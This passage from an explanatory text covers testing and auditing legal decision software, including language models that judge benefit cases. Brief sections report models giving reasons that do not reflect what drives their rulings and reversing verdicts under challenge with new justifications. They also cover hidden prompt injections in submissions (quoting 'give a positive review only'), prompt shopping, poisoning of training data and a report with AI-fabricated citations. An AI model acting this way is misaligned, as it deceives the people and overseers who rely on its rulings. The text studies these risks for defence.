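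Someone must first decide which facts are irrelevant to the repayment judge's ruling. The porter's name obviously is. Sympathy was irrelevant in the war crimes appeal, but if the porter is caring for his dying mother, that may be part of his hardship. If an examiner removes the mention of his mother from the file and the ruling changes, she may have found a bias or a correct application of the law, and she can determine which only from the agency's definition of hardship.

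### Comparing the reasons with what moves the result

A language model's ruling comes with fluent reasons, but Posner said in his lecture that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". For example, Karvonen and Marks found that models showed racial and gender bias in their decisions about applicants but gave no sign of it in their written reasoning, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed the bias.

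Human judges fail this check too. In the war crimes experiment, it was the defendant's character that affected the federal judges' decisions, but their written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention it.

To run the check, the examiner changes the facts that the ruling relies on, and then some that it doesn't mention. The examiner should use a file in which only one exception applies, such as the porter's. The cleaner qualifies both because she is behind with the rent and because the agency caused the error and she could not have known. If the ruling excuses her "because she is behind with the rent", and the model still excuses her after the examiner deletes the unpaid rent, that doesn't show the stated reason is false, since the correct result is the same without the rent.

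Another warning sign is a model that changes its reasons when it changes its ruling. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) reports that models grading other models' answers could reverse a verdict when challenged, especially by someone who claimed authority. The new justification often had little in common with the old one, which suggests that the model was constructing reasons for whichever verdict it had just given.

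### Arbitrators, courts and agencies that use models

The use of language models as judges has gone furthest in arbitration, where the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025, at first for construction disputes that the parties agree to have decided on documents alone. The system summarises each side's case, lets the parties correct the summary and drafts an award. According to the Association at the launch, a human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it. Feiner reports in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that the project's leader, Bridget McCormack, is a former chief justice of Michigan who used to review complaints that lower-court judges had overlooked key evidence. Construction firms can decline to use this service, a choice the cleaner doesn't have when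 a benefits agency bills her.

Courts mostly use language models out of public view. According to the University of Chicago Law School, surveys suggest that most American federal judges use AI tools in some way. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "simulated judgments" for opinions that a model helps to write while the judge keeps final control and responsibility. Christopher McNall, a British tax judge, disclosed in a 2025 decision that he had used AI to summarise documents, and said that the decision itself was his own. That same year, two American federal judges withdrew error-ridden orders. They later told the Senate that an intern had used ChatGPT on one and a law clerk had used another AI tool on the other.

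Nevada's unemployment agency chose the same basic arrangement as the arbitrators. How many errors the human reviewers catch depends on how they work. Martin (2026) argues in *An AI Playground for the Courts* that judges have few good tools to choose from and that the judiciary should run its own secure environment for testing the leading models.

### Cheap consistency and its risks

The case for a language model is strongest where human decision-makers are slow, expensive and inconsistent. A model can read a file in seconds, and the arbitration platforms promise much cheaper decisions. GPT-5's perfect score on the traffic accident case would be a large improvement on the judges, who reached the correct law about half the time. An agency with a backlog of 10,000 files might reasonably accept some instability in a model's decisions if the alternative is a two-year wait or a referee who excuses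 twice as many people as her colleague does.

But the person who wants a particular result also writes part of what the model reads. The porter could add a line to his letter in white type on a white background, telling the model to excuse him. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as "give a positive review only". The agency can expose hidden instructions by converting each submission to plain text and showing an official exactly what the model received. A visible claim of authority, such as "a retired judge has confirmed that this is hardship", may still influence the model.

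If the agency uses a model that anyone can rent, a claimant's adviser can also write 50 versions of a hardship letter, test them all on the model, and send the one that succeeds most often. A claimant who gave up on the second page of an award letter is unlikely to do this. Purushothama and colleagues use the term "prompt shopping" for a similar practice, in which lawyers and judges vary their questions. Someone might also tamper with a model before it reaches the agency. A speaker quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* cited research suggesting that, for as little as $60, a person could buy expired web domains and plant a false fact in the text that models learn from.

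Finally, the supplier can replace the model that acts as judge. In the trolley experiments, GPT-3.5 followed instructions about moral theory but often refused to decide, GPT-4 largely ignored the instructions, and o3-mini followed some of them. An agency that upgraded from each model to the next would have had three different judges without changing its instructions. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner, who works for a legal software company, argues that choosing a model is itself an exercise of legal judgment. At present, a company often makes that choice for its own commercial reasons, and Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) object in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* that private interests shape the models themselves.

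The agency can rent a dated version of the model that the supplier promises not to alter, and record that version in the decision log. But suppliers eventually withdraw old versions, and the agency then has to treat the replacement as a new judge. It should run the old files through both versions and have the head of policy review every case where the result changes. If the new model would bill 400 people whom the old one excused, she has to decide which model judged hardship correctly, even though the law has not changed.

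## Testing before release

Before the repayment judge sends its first bill, the agency should test it without affecting anyone. Different tests can establish different things, and it makes sense to start with the cheap ones.

| Test | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with expected answers | Whether the program is right in those cases | Any combination of facts that nobody tried |
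| Related cases compared | That the program breaks a principle of the law | An error that affects all the related cases alike |
| Separately written programs compared | That at least one is wrong wherever they disagree | Mistakes that the programmers share |
| Formal proof | That the code meets its specification for every input | A wrong specification, or false facts |
| Parallel run | How often the program and officials differ on real files | Mistakes that both make |
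| Random sample checked by hand | An upper limit on the error rate | Errors confined to rare circumstances |

### Cases with expected answers

A test case is a set of facts together with the result that the program should produce. A lawyer works out the result from the law, ideally before she sees the program's answer, and the programmer then runs the case. If the program is a language model, the programmer runs each case several times because the answer can vary. Merigoux found that French administrative bodies rely mainly on this method to check programs that apply the law. The method suits lawyers because their work involves applying rules to facts.

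The best test cases are those likely to break a programmer's assumptions. If hardship means savings under $300, the lawyer should include people with $299, $300 and $301. In Merigoux's example, a programmer working on family benefits assumes that each child belongs to one household, and a lawyer asks what happens when separated parents share custody. But a lawyer who cannot read the code has to guess where it might fail, and her training does not prepare her to do this.

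A program with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible input combinations. A computer can run them all quickly, but a lawyer writing the expected answers at ten minutes each would need almost a century of full-time work. The French income tax program has several thousand inputs. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra warned in 1970 that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none.

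The agency can reduce the number of cases it needs to test by reading the code. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that an analyst who can establish that a program treats a class of inputs alike needs to test only one of them. For example, if the code shows that the result depends only on who caused the error, whether the person could have known and whether there is hardship, eight cases are enough. However, reading code is not very reliable. Heartbleed, a serious security flaw in software used across the internet, came from a common programming error and went unnoticed for two years, although anyone could read the code.

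Testers can also cover every pair of facts instead of every combination. Eight well-chosen cases can include all four combinations of any two of the 20 inputs. At least one of those cases would describe someone who, like the night porter, caused the overpayment and is in hardship. That pair of facts is enough to distinguish the broad reading of the repayment rule from the narrow one. An error that appears only when three particular facts coincide could still go undetected.

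### When nobody has established the right answer

All of these cases need a reference answer, which is a correct decision established independently of the program. Often there is none, a difficulty software engineers call the oracle problem. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) describes finding the correct result for a single taxpayer as slow, expensive and prone to error. American tax statutes, regulations and rulings fill nearly 9,000 pages.

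A tax question usually has a right answer that a paid expert can find, but a borderline hardship case may have none until the agency's head of policy decides it. Merigoux suggests that tax offices could submit imaginary cases to a special court before releasing a program, and that the court's rulings would carry less weight than rulings on real disputes. Without such a court, the head of policy might settle only a hundred cases, so the agency also needs tests that don't require a reference answer for every case.

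### Comparing related cases

In metamorphic testing, an examiner changes one fact in a case and checks whether the result moves in a direction the law allows. For example, American law gives blind taxpayers a larger deduction, so a blind person should never owe more than a sighted person with an otherwise identical return. The examiner can check this without knowing the correct tax for either person.

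Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, applied the method to OpenTaxSolver, a free American tax program. With legal and tax experts, they wrote 16 such relations about disability, tax credits and deductions. Their tool then generated thousands of random returns for each relation, altered them, and compared the results. The program's 2018 and 2019 versions passed every test. The 2020 version broke seven of the 16 relations, including these four:

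| Relation for tax year 2020 | Comparisons | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| A couple with income above $56,844 gains nothing by claiming the earned income credit | 18,258 | 18,258 |
| A married person who files separately gains nothing by claiming it | 19,936 | 16,381 |
| Medical expenses below 7.5% of income do not change the tax | 36,160 | 15 |
| A couple whose itemised deductions exceed the standard deduction does not lose by using them | 36,235 | 10 |

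In the first two rows, the program gave people a credit without properly checking whether they qualified. The 2021 version passed the test for people who file separately only because the law changed that year to let them claim the credit. The ten failures in the last row seem to come from rounding when the refund is close to zero. The tool found the first of them in 46 seconds, and a lawyer writing cases by hand would probably never have found one. These counts come from invented returns, so they do not show what share of real taxpayers the errors affected. Those affected may have had to pay for the mistake, since the US Tax Court held in *Langley v. Commissioner* (2013) that even accidental misuse of tax software is no defence against a penalty.

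A lawyer has to confirm that each relation is true. For example, the earned income credit at first grows with earnings, so a person on very low wages who earns more can receive a larger refund. A tester who did not know this could reasonably assume that a taxpayer who earns more, all else equal, should not owe less, and would then report a bug in a correct program.

A program can also pass a test while being wrong for everyone. Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, describe a program that applies a flat 12 percent tax when the law sets a rate of 10 percent on the first $11,600 of income and 12 percent on the next part. Someone with a taxable income of $20,000 gets a bill for $2,400 instead of $2,168, but the program still passes a test that checks only whether people who earn more owe more. The researchers propose comparing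 rates of change across three incomes. Suppose the rate should rise from 12 to 22 percent at $40,525. Each extra dollar should then add 12 cents of tax between $35,000 and $40,525, and almost 18 cents on average between $35,000 and $48,000. A flat-rate program fails this test because it adds 12 cents in both ranges.

For the repayment judge, one relation might be that higher savings never change the decision from requiring repayment to excusing it. Another might be that a person never gets a worse result because the agency, rather than the person, caused the error. The broad and narrow readings both satisfy these relations, so the tests would catch a reversed sign but not misplaced brackets.

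### Comparing separately written programs

The agency could instead have two teams write the program separately and run both versions on 10,000 old files. If the versions disagree on 140 files, at least one version is wrong on each, and a lawyer has to work out 140 answers instead of 10,000. Whether she can trust the other 9,860 results depends on how often the two teams make the same mistake.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all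 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of another program they had already tested extensively.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases, given their individual failure rates. They did so on 1,255, and eight programs failed at once on two of those cases. Several students had made the same mistakes in geometry. For example, some checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also counts. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the joint failures partly to ambiguities in the specification, but Knight and Leveson, who had corrected the specification after an earlier experiment, thought that none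 of the shared faults they had examined came from it. An agency whose specification still contains an ambiguous sentence should expect more shared mistakes.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They tried 69 combinations of system, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million further cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many made the same mistake about the smallest circle enclosing three points, even when different companies' models had written them in different languages.

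Using separate versions still reduced failures. When the researchers grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. An agency can now get extra versions cheaply, so it has little reason not to compare them. But it should treat agreement between versions as weak evidence wherever the law is hard to read, because programmers and models are likely to make the same mistakes there.

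### Running the program beside officials

In a parallel run, officials continue to decide real cases while the program processes the same files, and its results have no effect on anyone. The officials should not see those results, or they may start to copy them. Someone else then examines the cases where the program's result differs from the official's decision.

A trial run before release tests the program on current records, including badly completed forms and fields that clerks use in unexpected ways. A model can behave differently on these records than it did on old files, as Amsterdam found when it piloted Smart Check. The run should last long enough to include seasonal cases, such as students who work only in the summer.

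Officials make mistakes too, so their decisions cannot serve as reference answers. Suppose the program and the officials each get 5 percent of 2,000 yes-or-no cases wrong, independently of each other. They will disagree on about 190 cases and make the same mistake in about five. If both follow a manual that misstates the law, they may agree on far more wrong decisions. The reviewer should therefore also check a random sample of the cases on which they agree.

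### What a formal proof guarantees

For some programs, a programmer can replace testing with proof. She writes a mathematical specification and a proof that the code satisfies it, and a computer checks each step of the proof. The proof covers every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. Kroll and colleagues note that the aviation industry has used related methods to ensure that guidance software never crashes.

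No tool can check every program for every property. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose such a checker did exist. Someone could then write a program that reads another program's text and uses the checker to test whether that program would stop when given its own text. The new program runs forever if the checker outputs "stops", and stops if it outputs "runs forever". When the new program is given its own text, the checker's output must be wrong.

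The same problem rules out some checks that an agency might want, such as a tool that determines whether any given program will ever send a wrong bill. Suppose a programmer takes a calculation that sends no bills and adds an instruction to send a wrong bill when it finishes. The tool would then have to determine whether the calculation ever finishes, which Turing showed is impossible in general. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs do.

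These results rule out a universal checker, but a programmer can still prove properties of a particular program, especially if she designs it with that in mind. Benefit rules are often simple enough to check exhaustively. If a rule depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, and a lawyer and a programmer write it as a formula, a computer can compare the code with the formula on all 1,048,576 combinations of those facts. A match on every combination amounts to a proof that the code follows the formula for those inputs.

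Like the Catala team's proof, a proof of this kind cannot detect a misread statute. If the formula wrongly contains the narrow reading, a program proved to match it will bill the night porter every time. To guard against this, Merigoux recommends also proving that the detailed rule achieves the law's stated purpose. For example, one article of French law says that family benefits depend on a household's income and number of children, and another gives the formula. A proof can confirm that the formula depends on both. If the repayment statute said that nobody should suffer hardship from repaying, an attempt to prove this for the narrow formula would fail, with the porter's case as a counterexample. Even a successful proof would assume that the hardship field in each file is correct.

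### How much a clean sample proves

A program can make errors even if a sample of its decisions contains none. If a lawyer checks 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds none wrong, she can say with 95 percent confidence only that the error rate is below about 1 percent, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A million decisions could still include about 10,000 wrong ones.

For other sample sizes, she can divide three by the number of cases. If the error rate is *p*, a sample of *n* cases has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of containing no errors. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* for small *p*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the formula to surgeons who report that none of their patients has had a certain complication.

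| Random cases checked, with no errors | Upper limit on the error rate | Wrong decisions this allows per million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A single error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 percent. The programmer can correct that error, but the lawyer then needs a new sample to test the corrected program. The worst program in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on almost 1 percent of cases but had passed its 200 acceptance tests. A program with that failure rate has about a one-in-seven chance of passing 200 tests.

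This method cannot establish very low error rates. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software on which lives depend would need a prohibitive amount of testing. A benefits agency can usually accept a higher error rate than an aircraft manufacturer, as long as it can find and correct the errors.

Random samples also often miss errors in rare circumstances. Suppose one person in 2,000 has a child in foster care, and the program gets every such case wrong. A random sample of 300 has an 86 percent chance of containing none of these cases, although 500 people in every million would receive a wrong decision. The lawyer should therefore list the unusual circumstances that the law treats differently and choose cases from each. If she checks 300 people who have a child in foster care and finds no errors, the limit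 on that group's error rate is also about 1 percent. She should report such groups separately, since adding them to the random sample would distort the overall error rate.

A random sample can also include too few people from less obscure groups. In 2016, about 3 million of 150 million American tax returns came from married people filing separately. A random sample of 300 returns would have included about six of theirs, and perhaps none that claimed the credit OpenTaxSolver later gave such filers by mistake.

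### Conditions for release

The agency should write down the error rate it will accept before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever rate it got. It needs a limit for each group the program affects, such as disabled people, people who speak another language and people with irregular wages, and separate limits for wrongly billing people and wrongly excusing them. Reviewing 300 cases from each of ten groups would take one lawyer about three months at ten minutes a case, which is affordable for a program that will send a million bills.

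If the program meets the limits, the next step is a pilot in which it decides a small number of real cases. A pilot can reveal problems that a parallel run cannot, such as people misunderstanding the letter or failing to reply, or officials approving drafts without reading them.

Before the pilot starts, the agency should also decide what result will stop it and who has the authority to do so. Kroll and colleagues describe a radiation machine whose faulty software caused six accidents and three deaths. Its engineers and operators were so confident in it that they did not recognise the problem even after several accidents. For the repayment judge, one wrong bill that nobody can explain should be enough to pause all similar cases.

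Finally, the agency must be able to find everyone affected by an error, refund them, and correct any record of the debt it has sent to other bodies. It should practise this during the pilot by reversing a few decisions from start to finish. If the cleaner wrongly pays $630 and gets it back within a week, the refund will repair most of the harm. A court cannot give a defendant back a month in jail, so a program that helps decide bail needs a much stricter error limit before anyone uses it.

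## Auditing a system in use

A program that passed its tests can still go wrong in use. The law changes, clerks start using a field differently, and officials stop reading the drafts. An audit examines a program and its use against stated criteria, and the auditor is someone who did not build it. An auditor of the repayment judge would work in roughly this order:

1. Fix the criterion. Nobody can check "Is the program fair?", but an auditor can check "Does it bill anyone whom Article 3 excuses?" If two measures of fairness conflict, the agency should choose between them now, before anyone has seen the figures.
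2. Obtain access to the program, its records and the people who run it.
3. Choose cases. A random sample of real decisions shows how common errors are, and invented cases reach circumstances that the sample misses.
4. Establish reference answers. A lawyer decides the cases without seeing what the program decided.
5. Measure. The auditor counts wrong bills and wrong excusals separately, and for each group of people.
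6. Trace causes, until she can name the rule, field or office habit behind each kind of error.
7. Report, and recheck after the repairs.

### What each kind of access shows

| Access | What the auditor can do | What she cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Submit invented cases and change one fact at a time | How often such cases occur, and what officials do with the output |
| Decision records | Count real outcomes and find the people affected | People who never applied, and facts that nobody recorded |
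| Source code | Find a misapplied rule without having to guess a case that triggers it | Whether the agency runs this version, with these settings |
| Staff and documents | Learn what the program is for and who chose each reading of the law | What the program actually does |

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors need at least query access. Models fitted to the same data can disagree, so an auditor who sees only the training data and procedure can't tell how the finished program would treat the cleaner. With query access, the auditor can run the cleaner's file through the program and see the result.

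However, querying a system reveals little about what its designers were trying to achieve. Around 2017, one of Facebook's ranking formulas gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", which promoted emotional posts. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company reconsider. Instead, the public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021.

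To learn how common an error is, the auditor needs records of real decisions. People in the UK and the EU have a legal right to the data an organisation holds about them, so if it refuses to share its records, researchers can ask volunteers to request their own data and pass it on. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) used data obtained under this right to study Uber's pay and pricing. Volunteers may differ from other people, so their data is better for proving that a fault exists than for measuring how many people it affects.

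The source code available to an auditor can be incomplete. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examines a social network from outside with only part of its code, and records the dead ends caused by having no access to engineers or undisclosed settings. Staff and documents fill some of these gaps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the companies that build the most advanced AI, lists as sources approval emails, request tickets, decision logs and interviews with the employees who run a process. An auditor of the unlawful benefit cancellations in Australia would have needed such records to discover that two teams were each relying on the other's understanding of the law.

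*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that an organisation's own staff know a system's internals best, but outsiders often observe behaviour that does not appear in controlled tests.

Companies often refuse auditors access to protect trade secrets or personal data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far an auditor can make up for this with more queries or computing power. They trained 1,650 small models and had simulated auditors estimate how far each model's average predictions for two groups differed. Queries and computing power helped more than seeing inside the model. But when the task was to detect a company that reported false answers, access to the internals was decisive. The models had only five inputs and used invented data, so we can infer little from the results about the exact trade-off for a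 benefits system. Still, an auditor who only wants to measure a disparity could reasonably accept 10,000 extra queries in place of the code, while one who suspects cheating should insist on more access.

### Pennsylvania's benefits screening tool

Pennsylvania's benefits website has a form called "Do I Qualify?" that predicts whether a household can get help with things like food or child care. The answer is unofficial, but a family that sees "ineligible" may never apply, and the form leaves no record to support a complaint. The state refused to release the source code, so Escher and Banovic (2020), in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, audited the tool using only queries.

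The auditors first built realistic test households from the Census Bureau's 2017 survey of Pennsylvania. The survey lacked answers to four of the form's questions. The auditors estimated three of these, including the household's savings, from other surveys. For the fourth, whether a young adult had grown too old for foster care, they assigned answers at random to match the statewide rate.

Next, a script filled in the form for 68,983 households. It ran at most ten sessions at once and paused whenever the site slowed down, so that real applicants could keep using the site. Meanwhile, a researcher with degrees in law and computer science independently coded the eligibility rules from hundreds of pages of statutes and manuals. Finally, the researchers ran the same households through this code and compared its answers with the site's.

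| Benefit | Eligible according to the tool | Eligible according to the auditors' code | An error they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child care | 0 | 3,198 to 4,641 | The tool refused everyone |
| School meals | 4,230 | 3,310 | It accepted a family of five with an income of $828,500, when the limit was $55,815 |
| Food assistance | 21,071 | 21,568 to 26,945 | It counted the wages of schoolchildren |

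The tool classified every household as ineligible for child care aid, though at least 4.6 percent were potentially eligible. The researchers entered ten of the potentially eligible households by hand to check that their script had not caused the error, and the result was the same for all ten. Because the households resemble real ones, the counts also give a rough idea of how many families each error affects.

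When the two programs disagree, the error may be in the auditor's. Escher and Banovic noticed that the state's manual on cash assistance still described payments to disabled people that the legislature had ended in August 2019, a month before the test. Auditors who trusted the manual would have reported correct refusals as errors.

They also say eligibility rules permit only one interpretation, yet they coded two versions of the child care rule because a parent with a job lined up may also qualify. They needed two versions for food assistance because the form does not ask about every deduction. The child care finding holds under either version, but the food assistance finding is much less precise. The tool wrongly turned away about 500 households under one version and almost 6,000 under the other. Before publishing, auditors should have a second lawyer decide a sample of the disputed cases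 without seeing either program's answer.

This method would not work on the full application form, because submitting invented applications is fraud. An agency that wants outsiders to audit the repayment judge should give them a test copy that accepts invented files and sends no bills.

### Changing one fact

Escher and Banovic traced some of the errors with paired tests, in which an auditor submits two cases that differ in a single fact. One test used a family of four in which the parents earned $39,000 and their sixteen-year-old son earned $5,000. The income limit for food assistance was $41,200, and the tool predicted that the family was ineligible. When a researcher set the son's wages to zero and ran the case again, the tool predicted that the family was eligible. The rules exclude the wages of a schoolchild who lives with a parent, so the tool was evidently counting the son's wages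 by mistake.

The state's form also asked women whether they had had an operation that prevents pregnancy. The researchers changed the answer for 9,074 households, and no result changed. The question was very intrusive and seems to have had no purpose.

Pairing makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose an auditor submits 400 files to the repayment judge twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The ruling stays the same in 380 pairs, is worse with the woman's name in 16 and worse with the man's name in 4. If the name had no consistent effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 85. If the auditor had instead compared 400 men's files with 400 different women's files, the same difference of three percentage points could easily be chance.

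Bias can enter through inputs other than the name, as it did in Amsterdam's model. A paired test that changes only the name will miss that bias, so the auditor also has to compare outcomes for real men and women.

### The four-fifths line

A common measure is the ratio of two groups' selection rates. Under US federal employment guidelines issued in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths suggests that a selection method harms a group. If a program selects 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the ratio is 0.8, exactly at the threshold.

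Whether an audit will detect that gap depends on its size. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√(0.5 × 0.5/*n* + 0.4 × 0.6/*n*) = 0.7/√*n*

If an audit finds rates of 50 percent in one group and 40 percent in another, with 100 people in each, the standard error of the gap is 0.07, so the gap of 0.10 is about 1.4 standard errors. With 400 in each group, it is about 2.9. Auditors usually attribute a gap to something other than chance only if it exceeds about two standard errors. If 50 and 40 percent are the program's true rates, the smaller audit will detect the gap about three times in ten and the larger one about eight times in ten.

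Cen and Alur compare this kind of test to a trial, in which the result depends on who has to prove what. Suppose the audit of 100 men and 100 women finds rates of 50 and 40 percent. If the law presumes that the program is fair, the program passes, because chance could explain the gap. If the employer has to prove that the true ratio of the two rates is above 0.8, the program fails. It would fail even if the audit had found 45 percent for both groups, because with so few people the true ratio could be as low as 0.74. Whoever commissions the audit should decide beforehand which side has the burden of proof.

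The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If the repayment judge excuses 99 percent of men and 98 percent of women, the ratio is 0.99 and looks excellent, but the program bills women twice as often as men.

Overall rates can hide gaps too. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency, whose staff search a commercial platform for candidates and send employers a shortlist. Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those who got jobs, a difference that could be chance. But for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, 7.43 percent of women and 9.45 percent of men reached the shortlist, a ratio of 0.79. For better-paid jobs the ratio was 0.83, which is above the four-fifths threshold, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of that size in an audit of nearly half a million records.

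The audit could not establish what caused these gaps. The data did not include candidates' qualifications, staff had kept no record of their search terms, and the platform's owner did not disclose how it ranks people. The data also included nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6 percent of the city's workforce. The agency may fail to reach them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

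### When a company can tell that it is being audited

Cen and Alur consider programs easier to audit than people, because staff who know that an auditor is watching can hide their preferences, whereas a program will give its usual answer. A company that sits between the auditor and the program can still change that answer before the auditor sees it. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the terms Japanese regulators used to search its public ad library for scams. Meta then ran the same searches itself and deleted the ads that came up, without checking ads systematically.

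A company that knows which cases are part of a fairness audit can pass by changing few answers. Godinot and colleagues prove that the company must change at least (*d* − *ε*)*n* answers to reduce the gap between two groups' acceptance rates from *d* to a tolerated *ε*, where *n* is the size of the smaller group. Suppose an auditor submits the cases of 200 men and 200 women and tolerates a gap of four percentage points. If the company's true acceptance rates are 50 percent for men and 40 percent for women, it can pass by accepting 12 more women.

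The auditor can check whether the company changes answers by including cases whose real results she already knows, perhaps from people who applied. If the company changes *m* of *N* answers and cannot recognise these cases, the probability that at least one of *k* such cases will reveal a change is 1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)*ᵏ*. If it changes 12 answers, about 3 percent of the total, 20 known cases give her a 46 percent chance of detecting the tampering.

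Godinot and colleagues improve the auditor's chances by hiding which cases she will use. The company has to answer a much larger set, say 10,000 cases, and a cryptographic method lets her retrieve 400 of the answers without revealing which ones. To reduce the gap in the whole set to four points, the company must now change 300 answers. The gap among the 400 will vary by chance, so to be safer the company might remove the gap in the whole set entirely, which takes 500 changes. With her 20 known cases, the auditor would then catch it 64 percent of the time.

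This only works if a regulator can order the company to take part. For the repayment judge, the auditor can more simply collect bills that people received and see whether the test copy produces the same ones.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, employers may use an automated hiring tool only if they ensure that a bias audit was done and give the required notices. The city began enforcing these rules in July 2023. Each year an independent auditor must calculate selection rates and ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary.

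For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. An employer who says that the score is one factor among several needs no audit, and an outsider cannot easily check that claim.

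Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, according to research that Galdón-Clavell cites. This is weak evidence of fair hiring, because an employer with a low ratio has a strong incentive to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool.

The rules also give auditors a lot of freedom. Cen and Alur note that the results must be "statistically significant", but the rules do not specify a test. Auditors must leave out anyone whose sex or race is missing from the records, and it is unclear whether they should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process. Two honest auditors could therefore report different ratios for the same employer. The law also does not set a minimum ratio. An employer who publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied, though a rejected applicant might still sue for discrimination.

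The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law and in December 2025 called the enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. City officials had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 percent never reached the right department.

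The misrouted calls matter because the city relied on complaints to find violations. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know about, and few of the employers in the student study had posted a notice. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

### Deloitte's review of the Australian compliance system

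In December 2024 the Australian government hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system behind the unlawful benefit cancellations. Deloitte examined it against operational policy, business rules and IT, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). Deloitte's report, published in July 2025, found widespread issues, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*.

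The report also cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment (Paoli, 2025). Neither Deloitte nor the department caught these errors before publication. A welfare academic raised them with a journalist, who took them to the department, according to correspondence from DEWR. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model to help create the report, and it maintained that the changes did not affect its findings (Fortune, 2025). It refunded part of the A$440,000 fee. Deloitte (2025) admitted in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The department published further corrections in February 2026.

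False references do not prove that the findings about the software are wrong, since an examiner can test software without reading academic papers. The invented quotation is more serious because a review of a system that had cancelled payments unlawfully depends on getting the law right. The academic Chris Rudge, quoted in AM 920 The Answer's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, objected to "misstating the law to the Australian government in a report that they rely on". An agency should check an auditor's quotations and rerun some of the auditor's cases before it accepts the report.

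### Who audits, and who can compel a repair

| Auditor | Who chooses the questions | Usual access | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | The organisation | Code, documents and staff | Managers decide, often in private |
| Criterion auditor | A law or published standard | Whatever the criteria require | The system fails, and a regulator may act |
| Journalist | The journalist | Queries, and records from requests or leaks | Publicity |
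| Ombudsman or public auditor | The office, within its legal powers | Records, documents and officials | Published recommendations |

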